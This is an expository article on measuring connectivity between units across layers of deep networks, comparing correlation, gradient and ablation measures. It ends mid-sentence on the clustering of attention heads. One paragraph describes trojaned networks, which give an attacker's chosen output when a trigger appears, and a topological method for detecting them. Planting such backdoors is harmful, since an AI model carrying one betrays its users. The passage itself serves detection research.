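# Functional connectivity between neurons across layers as a way to trace concept circuits in deep networks

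## Neurons, concepts, circuits and three kinds of connection

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. An image classifier starts from the pixels of a photograph, and its last layer gives one score for each category in the training data. If the network classifies cars well, many components across several layers will respond to cars or parts of cars. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, can often find such components one at a time, but it is harder to establish which of them work together. A component that responds to wheels may feed a component in the next layer that responds to whole cars, or the two may simply respond to the same photographs.

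Functional connectivity is a neuroscience term for statistical dependence between the activity of two parts of a nervous system. In an artificial network, researchers measure it by recording two components over many inputs and calculating how closely their activity varies together. Components that carry the same concept tend to score highly, but a high score does not show that one component passes the concept to the other. Determining whether it does requires other methods.

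### Units, activations and gradients

The smallest component researchers usually track is the unit, or neuron. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a unit is a channel, which is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a unit is one hidden dimension, or one entry in a list of numbers the network computes for each word or word fragment. Transformers also contain attention heads, larger components that carry information from one position in a text to another. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input or, for a channel, the map of numbers it outputs across the image.

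In the simplest case a unit multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces any negative total by zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The last step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Training sets the weights and the constant b, which then stay the same for every input. Suppose a car unit receives input from a wheel unit with weight 0.6 and from a window unit with weight 0.5, and b is −1. On a photograph of a car, both earlier units have an activation of 2, so the car unit's activation is 1.2 + 1.0 − 1 = 1.2. On a photograph of a bicycle, the wheel unit has an activation of 1.5 and the window unit has an activation of 0. The total is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so ReLU sets the car unit's activation to 0.

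The gradient of the car unit with respect to the wheel unit is how much the car unit's activation changes per small change in the wheel unit's activation. On the car photograph it is 0.6, the same as the weight. On the bicycle photograph it is 0, because a slightly larger wheel activation still leaves the total below zero. The gradient therefore depends on the input as well as on the weights, which are the same for every input.

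In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a running sum called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to all later ones, so a head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 20 without acting through the layers between them.

### The car detector in InceptionV1

In this literature, a concept is a property of inputs that people can recognise and that a network may represent, such as "wheel" or "tabby cat". A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers propose as the part that computes or carries something specific. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit more strictly, as a subgraph whose nodes are units, or weighted combinations of units, and whose edges are the weights between adjacent layers. They traced several circuits by hand in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into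 the ImageNet categories.

In one of these circuits, a unit in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network, responds to cars. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that the three units in the preceding layer, mixed4b, with the largest weights to the car unit respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. In a convolutional network, the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A person can read the rough layout of a car from the grids in this circuit, because the car unit responds most strongly when there are wheels at the bottom of the patch of image it covers and windows at the top.

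Olah and colleagues point out that a claim about a circuit is falsifiable, since someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens after an edit to its weights. For the car circuit, they present the weights and images that show what each unit responds to, but they don't report such an edit. The weights they display are also slightly simplified. InceptionV1 compresses a layer's channels into a smaller number, applies a ReLU, and then applies the larger filter. The published grids multiply the weights of the compression and the larger filter together and leave out the ReLU.

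InceptionV1 has a dedicated car unit in mixed4c but none in the next layer, where the car signal spreads across a number of units that respond mainly to dogs, so one concept can occupy many units. A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things. One in mixed4e, a later layer, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues optimised images to activate this unit and found that they contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visual property common to all of them. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

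The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or a weighted combination of units. A layer with 500 units can have only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. If cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, their features can share units with little interference, because a later layer can still detect which of them is present. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic units can also arise without superposition, when features are at perfect right angles but their directions do not line up with individual units.

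Because of mixed units, much recent work replaces neurons with sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any one input. These directions are often easier to interpret than neurons, but Shi and colleagues caution that the network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well.

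Hand tracing of this kind does not scale. Mixed4b and mixed4c have 512 units each, which makes about 262,000 pairs between two layers of a network that is small by present standards. Each pair may have a grid of weights, and interpreting a weight requires knowing what both units respond to. Olah and colleagues describe spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, and they still could not explain the role of the many small weights they found alongside the large ones that make up their circuits. In a transformer, the residual stream also connects units that are several layers apart, which adds more pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, a modest language model, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, which gives 507,904 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

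Polysemantic units make weights even harder to interpret. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can read them separately. A weight also doesn't show which inputs make a connection matter. Recording activity solves part of this problem, since the researcher chooses the inputs. The meaning of a connectivity score then depends on its input distribution, the set of inputs over which it is computed. For example, if the inputs were all street scenes, the unit for cats and cars would look like a plain car unit.

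### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem decades earlier. Brain imaging had become good at showing which regions were active in a task but revealed little about how they affected one another. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, trace the idea of effective connectivity to Gerstein and Perkel, who in the 1960s tried to interpret simultaneous recordings from several neurons. Friston (1994) reviewed the distinction between functional and effective connectivity in brain imaging. In *Functional and Effective Connectivity* (2011), Friston devoted the first of three sections to the subject's history.

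*Brain connectivity* (Sporns, 2007) describes three kinds of connection. The first, structural connectivity, is the physical wiring, meaning synapses and fibre tracts in a brain, or connection strength read from the weights alone in an artificial network. The weight of 0.6 between the wheel unit and the car unit in the example above is structural connectivity, and it exists whether or not the network ever receives a picture of a car.

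Functional connectivity is a statistical measure. In *Interactions Among Neuronal Systems Assessed with Functional Neuroimaging*, Büchel and Friston define it as "temporal correlations between spatially remote neurophysiological events" and add that it does not explain how the correlations come about. Two neurons may correlate because one drives the other or because a third source drives both, which is known as common input. For example, the wheel and window units in mixed4b are in the same layer, so neither can affect the other, yet they will tend to rise and fall together over a varied set of photographs because cars have both wheels and windows. In *Dynamic Causal Modelling*, a Serious Science talk for the general public, Friston says that two correlated regions are likely to be doing similar things, but that the correlation does not reveal how activity in one influences activity in the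 other. The same is true of correlated units in an artificial network.

Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one unit on another. Sporns describes a functional connectivity matrix as symmetric, since the correlation of A with B equals that of B with A, whereas an effective connectivity matrix need not be, since A may influence B without B influencing A.

Direction alone does not distinguish effective from functional connectivity. Friston and colleagues class Granger causality as functional connectivity even though it has a direction. It tests whether the past of one signal helps predict the future of another, which is still a form of statistical dependence in recorded data. For effective connectivity, they require an explicit model of causal influence.

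Neuroscientists need such a model largely because they cannot see or control most of what they study. Büchel and Friston give a simple version, a regression that predicts activity in one region as a weighted sum of activity in others. Its coefficients measure influence only if the model includes the right regions and connections. Friston (2009) describes another obstacle in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. The scanner records changes in blood supply, which typically peak about four seconds after the neural activity, with delays that differ between regions. A region that became active second can therefore appear first in the data.

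None of this applies to a trained network. Researchers can read every activation exactly, they know that earlier layers feed later ones and not the reverse, and they can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network from there. Setting an activation and observing what changes downstream is an intervention that measures effective connectivity without a fitted model. The result is still specific to the input and the value chosen.

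Ablation, one of two interventions that recur throughout this literature, removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. In the worked example, zeroing the wheel unit lowers the car unit's activation from 1.2 to 0 on the car photograph but doesn't change it on the bicycle photograph.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. A researcher might run the network on an image of a car, save the wheel unit's activation, and insert it while the network processes an image of a dog. If the car unit then becomes more active, the wheel unit influences it in that setting. Both methods can mislead, partly because they can put a network into states that no real input would produce.

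### Two uses of one term

Some interpretability researchers, but not all, use "functional connectivity" in the neuroscientists' sense. In *Transformer Connectomics*, for example, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for correlations between the activity of attention heads over a large body of text, and compute structural connectivity from the weights alone. They also treat common input as the main source of error in their measurements, since all heads in a layer read from the same residual stream.

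Rajaram and colleagues use the term more broadly. They describe functional connectivity as the interdependence of activations across layers in response to a particular set of inputs, which sounds like a correlation. The score they compute, cross-layer attribution, multiplies the size of the earlier unit's activation by a gradient of the later unit's response. They chose the term to contrast their method with circuits derived from weights alone, and their score does depend on the inputs. But a gradient follows the network's computation from one unit to the next. The wheel and window units are both in mixed4b, so the gradient between them would be exactly zero, however strongly they correlate. In the neuroscientists' scheme, this score is closer to effective connectivity.

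It is easy to miss whether a functional connectivity score is a correlation or contains a gradient, and the difference affects what a result can support. If a paper reports strong functional connectivity between a wheel unit and a car unit, a reader who assumes a correlation will rightly ask whether the two units share a common input. A reader who knows that the score contains a gradient will instead ask how well the effect of a very small change predicts the effect of a large one.

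From here on, functional connectivity means a correlation measure, except where the text reports an author's wider use of the term. Scores based on gradients or on silencing (ablating) units are called influence measures, because they estimate how much a change in one unit changes another. In the worked example, the wheel unit's activation times the gradient is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on the car photograph, and ablating the wheel unit happens to lower the car unit's activation by the same amount. If b were −1.5, the car unit would start at 0.7 and ablation could lower it by at most 0.7, but activation times gradient would still be 1.2.

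## What a correlation between units in two layers can and cannot show in theory

The correlation between an earlier unit and a later one depends on the weight between them and on every other unit in the earlier layer. Two units can therefore be strongly correlated even if the weight between them is zero, or uncorrelated even if it is large. Both cases are easiest to see when the later unit only adds up its weighted inputs, without a ReLU.

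### The linear case

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the activations in one layer and z the activation of a unit in the next:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The covariance of two units is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their deviations from their own means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Write Sᵢⱼ for the covariance of earlier units i and j, and S for the whole table of these covariances. The covariance of aᵢ with a sum is the sum of its covariances with each term, so

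cov(aᵢ, z) = wᵢSᵢᵢ + (wⱼSᵢⱼ added up over all other units j)

In matrix notation the right-hand side is entry i of Sw, and the variance of z is wᵀSw. Therefore

corr(aᵢ, z) = (Sw)ᵢ / (sd(aᵢ) · √(wᵀSw))

Only one term of (Sw)ᵢ contains unit i's weight. Each of the other terms is another unit's weight multiplied by that unit's covariance with unit i. If the earlier units were uncorrelated, these other terms would be zero and the correlation would be proportional to unit i's weight times its standard deviation. Units in the same layer are rarely uncorrelated, because they respond to the same inputs.

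Suppose a wheel unit a₁ and a window unit a₂ each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9 over some set of photographs. Suppose also that a later unit z copies the wheel unit, so z = a₁. The window unit then has a correlation of 0.9 with z, even though the weight between them is zero and ablating the window unit would not change z.

A bicycle detector might respond to wheels without windows, with z = a₁ − 0.9a₂. Its covariance with the window unit is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so their correlation is also 0, even though raising the window unit's activation by 1 lowers the bicycle unit's by 0.9. The wheel unit has a weight of 1, but its correlation with the bicycle unit is only 0.44.

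The correlation vanishes only if the bicycle unit's weight is exactly −0.9, but training could push the weight towards that value. The slope of the best linear prediction of the wheel unit from the window unit is also 0.9, so the bicycle unit's activation is the part of the wheel signal that the window unit doesn't predict. If training favours a unit that detects this remainder, the weight will move towards −0.9.

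Statisticians call an input like the window unit a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which x₁ = s + d contains a signal and a disturbance, and x₂ = d contains only the disturbance. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s exactly, so the two weights are equally large even though x₂ is unrelated to s. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) counts it as a fault when an explanation method gives importance to a suppressor, and notes that gradient-based methods do so because their scores reduce to the weights in a linear model. That criticism is fair when the goal is to find variables that carry information about the target. Circuit tracing looks for units that affect the target, so there the weight is right and the zero correlation is misleading.

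Neuroscientists convert decoder weights into covariances. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* trained linear decoders on brain recordings and multiplied their weights by the covariance of the data, a step known as the Haufe transformation. The paper used this step because a decoder can give a large weight to a source with no relevant signal in order to cancel noise. The product, Sw, is the numerator of the correlation above, up to scale.

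### How a shared concept produces correlation

Two units can also correlate because both respond to the same concept. The law of total covariance separates this part from the rest. If the inputs fall into classes, such as photographs with and without a car, then

cov(X, Y) = average covariance within the classes + covariance of the class means

Two units with no connection between them can be correlated because both respond more strongly to the same class. Suppose cars and a second class are equally common, and the two units vary independently within each class. Each unit has a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and its mean is 2 higher on cars than on the other class. The covariance within the classes is 0. Each unit's class means lie 1 above and 1 below its overall mean, so the covariance of the class means is 1. Each unit's total variance is 2, with 1 from within the classes and 1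 from between them, so the correlation is 1/2 = 0.5.

More generally, if a share p of the inputs contains the concept and the means are d within-class standard deviations apart, the correlation is p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²). It depends heavily on how common the concept is among the inputs:

| Share of inputs with the concept | Correlation, means 2 apart | Correlation, means 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
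| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Correlation is a reasonable way to find units that carry the same concept, provided the inputs include enough examples with and without it. But a car unit in layer 5 and a car unit in layer 9 will correlate whether the layer 9 unit computes its signal from the layer 5 unit or from other units.

The last row of the table shows why a researcher who records only car photographs may miss both units. If every input contains a car, the car signal is constant and contributes nothing to the covariance. With mixed inputs, the shared signal outweighs everything else. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with means 4 apart, and a connection between the units gives them a correlation of 0.3 within each class. The overall correlation then rises only from 0.80 to 0.86. If the connection is inhibitory and the correlation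 within each class is −0.5, the overall correlation is still +0.70.

Neuroscientists present each stimulus many times and distinguish signal correlation, the correlation of the average responses, from noise correlation, the correlation of the fluctuations around those averages. *Encoding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Local Field Potential Spectra* notes that noise correlations exclude all effects of shared stimulation because they are measured at a fixed stimulus. A trained network normally produces identical activations each time it processes the same input, so it has no noise in this sense. The nearest equivalent is variation among different inputs of one class, which is a poor substitute because photographs of cars, for example, still differ in viewing angle, size and background, and two units may both respond to any of these.

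Fitting the shared response and the connection together does not necessarily separate them. Neuroscientists often model a neuron's activity as the sum of its tuning to the stimulus, its coupling to other recorded neurons and some unobserved source. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that common ways of fitting such models typically give biased estimates, because the data do not determine a unique split between the terms.

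### What layer order settles

By a principle due to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which *Empirical methods that provide physical descriptions of dynamic cellular processes* applies to cell biology, a dependence between X and Y means that X causes Y, Y causes X, or some Z causes both. Layer order rules out one of these, since a unit in layer 9 cannot affect a unit in layer 5 within a single pass through the network. (When a language model generates text, its output becomes part of its next input, so late units can affect early ones at the next word. Recording on a fixed text avoids this.)

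A correlation between units in two layers may come from common input, which is always present in a network because every unit's activation depends on the same photograph or text. Knowing the wiring does not rule this out, because when two layers are densely connected, every unit in the first connects to every unit in the second. The existence of a connection is therefore no evidence that it matters.

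Collecting more data cannot by itself show whether a correlation is causal. In *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025) apply a general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, to the question of whether brain waves influence behaviour or merely accompany the neural firing that does. The theorem implies that no amount of passive recording can answer such a question without causal assumptions or an experiment. They propose comparing behaviour when the waves are only recorded with behaviour when an experimenter sets them. Setting the waves is the equivalent of an intervention in a network.

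### Five assumptions and how they fail

Treating a high correlation as a connection and a low one as no connection relies on at least five assumptions.

One assumption is that no third source drives both units. The copy unit breaks this assumption, because the window unit correlates with the copy unit only through whatever makes wheels and windows occur together. *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls* demonstrates the problem with three simulated signals. Two had no connection to each other but received delayed input from the third, and their coherence, a measure of correlation at each frequency, peaked clearly at 40 Hz. Removing the third signal's contribution reduced the coherence substantially, but this was possible only because the simulation had recorded that signal.

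The dependence must also be roughly linear, or at least monotonic, for a correlation to detect it. Monotonic means that as one unit increases, the other only rises or only falls. Suppose a takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often and a later unit computes z = a − 2·max(0, a − 1). Then z is 0, 1 and 0, so both the ordinary correlation and the rank correlation are zero, although a completely determines z. A single ReLU unit can't behave like this, because its response to any one input is monotonic. The example needs an intermediate unit to compute max(0, a − 1), so the risk of missing a dependence this way is greater between layers that are further apart.

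A third assumption is that the inputs represent the conditions of interest. This can fail because every photograph contains a car or, less obviously, because researchers selected the inputs by what the network does with them. Suppose two unconnected units in different layers are each on for half of all photographs, independently of each other, and the network outputs "vehicle" if either is on. Among photographs with that output, the units are never both off, and the other three combinations are equally likely, so the units have a correlation of −0.5. This is collider bias, a dependence between two causes that appears when researchers select on their common effect. Researchers who keep only the images that a classifier labels correctly may introduce it without noticing.

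Pairwise correlation can also miss dependencies that appear only when more than two units are examined together. An exclusive-or (XOR) unit, for example, is on when exactly one of its two sources is on. Replacing a in the formula above with a₁ + a₂, where each source is 0 or 1, gives such a unit. If the sources are independent and each is on half the time, neither correlates with the XOR unit, though together they determine it. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, study such cases and suggest testing each variable against sets of up to two others. For two layers of 512 units, that would mean testing about 67 million triples instead of 262,000 pairs.

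How often this matters in a real network is uncertain. The correlation is exactly zero only when the other source is on half the time, and many units and most sparse autoencoder features are on far less often. If each source is on for 5% of inputs, the two are seldom on together, and each has a correlation of about 0.67 with the XOR unit.

Finally, influences must not cancel out, which can happen in two ways. In the bicycle unit, the window unit's influence is cancelled by that of a correlated neighbour, and ablating the window unit reveals the influence at once. Cancellation is harder to detect when it occurs between a unit's direct and indirect effects. Marx and colleagues recall an old example in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects are equal in size, pill use and thrombosis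 are independent. Similarly, a transformer head could affect a later head directly through the residual stream and have an equal but opposite effect through a head in between. Ablating the first head would then show no effect either, unless the researcher also held the intermediate head fixed.

Proofs for linear and discrete systems show that exact cancellation has probability zero if the connection strengths are drawn at random. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and even near-cancellation can hide a connection in a finite sample.

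### Controlling for other units

The usual way to correct for common input is partial correlation. The partial correlation of two units given a third is the correlation between what remains of each after subtracting its best linear prediction from the third. According to *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, partial correlation in brain imaging removes many confounded and indirect links that ordinary correlation includes, but the results are much less reliable. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* adds that partial correlation needs more observations than brain regions and can create false links, because controlling for a common effect produces collider bias.

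A network can process as many inputs as a researcher likes, and layer order shows which units could be common effects. The difficulty is that a network is exactly deterministic. For three variables the formula is

r(a₂, z given a₁) = (r₂z − r₁₂r₁z) / √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁z²))

For the copy unit, r₁z is 1, so the formula gives 0/0 and the partial correlation is undefined, although the sensible answer would be zero. This happens because subtracting the wheel unit's contribution from z leaves a constant, and nothing has a correlation with a constant. For the bicycle unit, the remainder of z is exactly −0.9 times the remainder of a₂, so the partial correlation is −1, and it would still be −1 if the weight were −0.01. In general, if no input to a linear unit is a linear combination of the others, controlling for all the other inputs gives a partial correlation of 1 or −1 for any nonzero weight and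 an undefined one for a zero weight. A multiple regression would recover the weights themselves, but anyone with access to the network can look them up.

Partial correlation works better when the later unit has some input that was not recorded. If each unit also receives an independent, unrecorded input with standard deviation 1, the partial correlation of the window unit becomes 0 with the copy unit and about −0.37 with the bicycle unit. If that input has a standard deviation of 2, the correlation with the bicycle unit shrinks to −0.19, though the weight has not changed. If the unrecorded input correlates with the window unit, the problem of common input returns. In practice, researchers control for a few signals and accept the confounding that remains. Li and colleagues, for example, remove one shared signal from their analysis of attention heads, the overall size of the residual stream.

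More elaborate methods that infer a causal graph from conditional independence also fail when one variable determines another. Suppose X affects Y, Y affects Z, and Y is an exact function of X. Once X is known, Y adds no information about Z, so Y and Z are independent given X. X and Z are also independent given Y. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure, deletes the link between two variables whenever it finds such an independence. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows that the PC algorithm would delete both links to Z, including the true one from Y.

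*Factored space models* (2024) points out that when some variables are exact functions of others, usually no causal graph matches all the independencies in the data. Neural networks are an extreme case. If each layer depends only on the one before, holding all the activations in one layer fixed leaves no variation in any later layer.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects dependence of any shape. In the example where z is 0, 1 and 0 when a is 0, 1 and 2 respectively, the correlation is zero but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all of the uncertainty about z.

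Using mutual information instead of correlation removes the assumption of linearity but none of the others. If the wheel and window activations are jointly Gaussian, the window unit shares 1.2 bits with the copy unit, which it doesn't affect, and 0 bits with the bicycle unit, which it does affect. The balanced XOR unit also shares 0 bits with each of its sources individually.

Conditional mutual information, which holds a third variable fixed, does better in some of these cases. It gives 1 bit for each XOR source given the other. For the window unit and the copy unit, given the wheel unit, it gives the sensible answer of zero. But for the bicycle unit it is infinite, because once a₁ is fixed, z is an exact function of a continuous variable, and a real number can carry unlimited information. As with partial correlation, the result does not show how strong the connection is.

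*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that in a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function, such as the sigmoid, the information that a whole layer carries about the input is infinite if the input is continuous and constant if it is discrete. Similarly, if two units each have a different activation for every one of 1,024 photographs, a naive calculation yields 10 bits of mutual information between them, however they are related.

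Researchers estimate mutual information by sorting activations into bins or adding artificial noise, so the estimate depends on the bin width or the amount of noise. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) illustrates this with a layer that separates inputs by class, where the class label carries 2 bits. Bins narrower than the gaps between the classes give an estimate of about 2 bits, while wider bins give an estimate near zero.

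Partial information decomposition divides the information that several sources carry about a target into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, where synergy is what only the combination provides. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) applies it to psychiatric symptoms. In an example with stress, sleep and concentration, partial correlation finds only the link from sleep to concentration. The decomposition attributes about 71% of the information about concentration to sleep alone, 7% to redundancy and 21% to the synergy of stress and sleep. Such a method could detect an XOR unit, but it would still describe dependence in recorded activity, which common input can distort.

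### From discovery scores to the effects of ablation

Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder features by a score computed from recorded activity, such as the correlation between a feature and a behaviour of the model. They then ablate the chosen features, or steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined what such scores determine about the effects of these interventions. They analyse the log-probability of the correct answer, but the argument applies equally to a later unit if its activation varies smoothly with the activations of the layer under study.

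Write H for the activations at that layer, F(H) for the output that the rest of the network computes from them, and Δ(H) for the change that an intervention makes. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of the intervention as

α = average over inputs of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where ∇F is the gradient of the output. This is an influence measure, the effect of a very small change scaled up to the size of the actual one.

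Their first result is that recorded activity does not in general determine α. If the activations on all available prompts lie in a flat plane within a larger space, we can add to F a linear function that is zero on the plane and rises away from it. The output on every prompt stays the same, so every correlation, rank test and regression coefficient does too. But the added function changes the effect of an intervention that pushes the activations off the plane, and a suitable slope can give that effect any size and either sign. The data therefore do not constrain α unless the average change in activations lies within the directions along which they vary across prompts.

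The proof treats the altered function as possible even if a transformer could not compute it or training would not produce it, so the result concerns what the data alone determine. For a known network, the gradient provides the missing information. Guo and colleagues found that more than 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside the span of their prompts. This is unsurprising because they compared at most eleven prompts at a time in a space of thousands of dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the span would fill the space and this particular argument would no longer apply.

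Their theorem does not have this limitation. It concerns a linear probe, here a regression of the output on a feature's activation, and the change ρ that the probe's slope implies for an intervention. The gap between the two quantities is exactly

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

The identity holds for any distribution of activations with finite variances, as long as F is differentiable, its gradient has finite variance, and the probe's input varies.

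The omitted-variable term accounts for the error in the copy and bicycle examples. A probe's slope includes the effects of everything that varies with the feature, while an intervention changes only the feature. The window unit's slope is 0.9 with the copy unit, on which its true effect is 0, and 0 with the bicycle unit, on which its true effect is −0.9. In both cases the slope exceeds the true effect by 0.9, which is the wheel unit's weight multiplied by its covariance with the window unit.

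The Stein residual can arise when the response is curved. For example, if an activation is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is its cube, a line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at each point is 3. The residual is zero if the response is linear or the activations are Gaussian.

The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because ablation makes a larger change on inputs where the feature is more active, and the output may also be more sensitive there. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with an activation x that is 0 or 2 equally often and an output of x²/4. The probe implies that ablation changes the output by −0.5 on average, while the attribution is −1. The actual average change is −0.5, so here the probe is right and the attribution is twice the true value.

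Guo and colleagues tested the attribution in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one sparse autoencoder at one layer of each, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They computed most quantities within groups of prompts that had the same task, answer and length, because covariance across pooled prompts also includes differences between the groups (the law of total covariance). When they pooled all the prompts of a task, these differences typically accounted for 63% to 82% of a probe's coefficient, so the pooled probe mostly measured the prompt's answer and length.

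For features chosen by FDFI, a published importance score that allows for dependence among features, the median attribution was 3% to 5% of the probe's coefficient. For features chosen for their large coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. The attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect in all 380 of these cases, but this is weak evidence for the attribution because it is a gradient, which is by definition the effect of a very small step. When the steering step was five times a feature's maximum activation, the attribution differed from the measured effect by more than half the attribution's own size for most of the features chosen by FDFI.

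Ablating single features is a harder test. Where ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and the probe used only the last position in the prompt, where many features are never active. Probes that averaged over all positions largely avoided missing these features. They still overstated the attribution, and their sign disagreed with it in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of probe. Some of the disagreement over signs is noise. Among features chosen by FDFI whose steering attribution and coefficient were both clearly different from zero, the signs were opposite in 27 of 141 cases.

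The choice of score also changed which features the researchers would have picked. For each task, they selected up to ten features by attribution and the same number by correlation, then ablated each set on prompts they had not used for selection. The attribution sets had the larger average effect in all 28 combinations of model and task. However, the researchers designed this comparison after seeing their overall results, and it measures the effect of ablation, which is exactly what attribution selects for. The attribution sets also had a larger effect than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the uncertainty across tasks was too great to separate the two methods. A score based only on recorded activity may therefore still be useful for choosing features to ablate if it accounts for how the features depend on one another.

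## Recording activity in neurons and attention heads

Researchers can turn the correlations between all pairs of units into a graph, with units as nodes and correlations as link strengths. Early studies mostly used the graph to study properties of a whole network, such as how well it would perform on new images, rather than to trace a concept.

### Correlation graphs in image classifiers

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, estimated how much worse an image network would do on new images than on its training images. They averaged each channel's output on each image and correlated all pairs of channels, including pairs in distant layers. They linked the most similar pairs first, then gradually relaxed the threshold to link less similar ones. Loops form as links are added. For example, channel A may link to B, B to C, C to D and D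 to A while opposite corners remain unlinked. The loop fills in once the opposite corners also link. Persistent homology, a technique from topology, records the thresholds at which each loop appears and disappears.

Networks with longer-lasting loops tended to lose less accuracy on new images, with an average correlation of −0.76. A linear formula based on the loops predicted test scores with an average error of 4.6 percentage points for dividing images into regions and 8.45 points for recognising objects. The formula was less reliable on datasets not used to fit it. For one small network, the average error on such a dataset was 22 points.

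In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) extended the method to larger networks by sampling 3,000 units at a time. Their predictions accounted for 93% of the variation in the accuracy gap in one collection of 54 networks but only 56% in another collection of 96. The same loop statistics also clearly separated the networks by depth. Depth strongly affects the gap, so the method may succeed partly by detecting depth, although Ballester and colleagues report a similar trend among networks of equal depth.

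Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the loops to find trojaned networks. A trojaned network behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small white pattern in one corner, and then gives an answer that an attacker chose. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, they reported long-lasting loops in trojaned networks that were missing from clean ones. Some links in these loops joined units near the input to units near the output, and the researchers interpreted these links as short-cuts. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on such attacks, gives the same interpretation. But each link is only a correlation. If a trigger activates an early unit and its signal then travels through every layer to a late unit, the two units will correlate even though nothing has bypassed the layers between them. The graph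 can therefore help to detect a trojan, but it doesn't show the route the trojan's signal takes.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of units with a shared function. They clustered the units of image classifiers twice, first using the weights as links and then using squared rank correlations. Within each layer, they compared a cluster's units with 19 random groups of the same size. Removing a cluster's units from a layer badly damaged accuracy more often than expected, though the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. Units in a cluster also tended to respond to similar visual features, but they did not reliably favour the same image category.

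These results suggest that correlated units often have related functions, but clusters based only on the weights gave the same kind of evidence. Hod and colleagues examined one layer at a time, so they did not test whether any link between layers carried a signal.

### Correlating attention heads

Li and colleagues apply the approach to the attention heads of language models. At each token (a word or word fragment), a head adds a vector to the residual stream. They reduce this vector to its length:

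xᵢ(t) = ‖oᵢ(t)‖

Here oᵢ(t) is the vector that head i adds at token t. Its length measures how much the head adds, whatever the content, so two heads correlate if they are active on the same tokens, even if they write unrelated information.

The plain version of their measure correlates two heads' lengths over all tokens. The partial version controls for the length of the residual stream to reduce the effect of common input, but this removes only one number per token from a stream with 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. Two heads that both respond to names, for example, will still correlate. The paper's notation also suggests that Li and colleagues measure the stream before the first layer, in which case the correction leaves out everything earlier heads have added. Strong correlations between heads in the same layer remain after the correction.

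To find groups of heads, Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero and apply the Louvain algorithm, which merges nodes step by step to increase a score called modularity:

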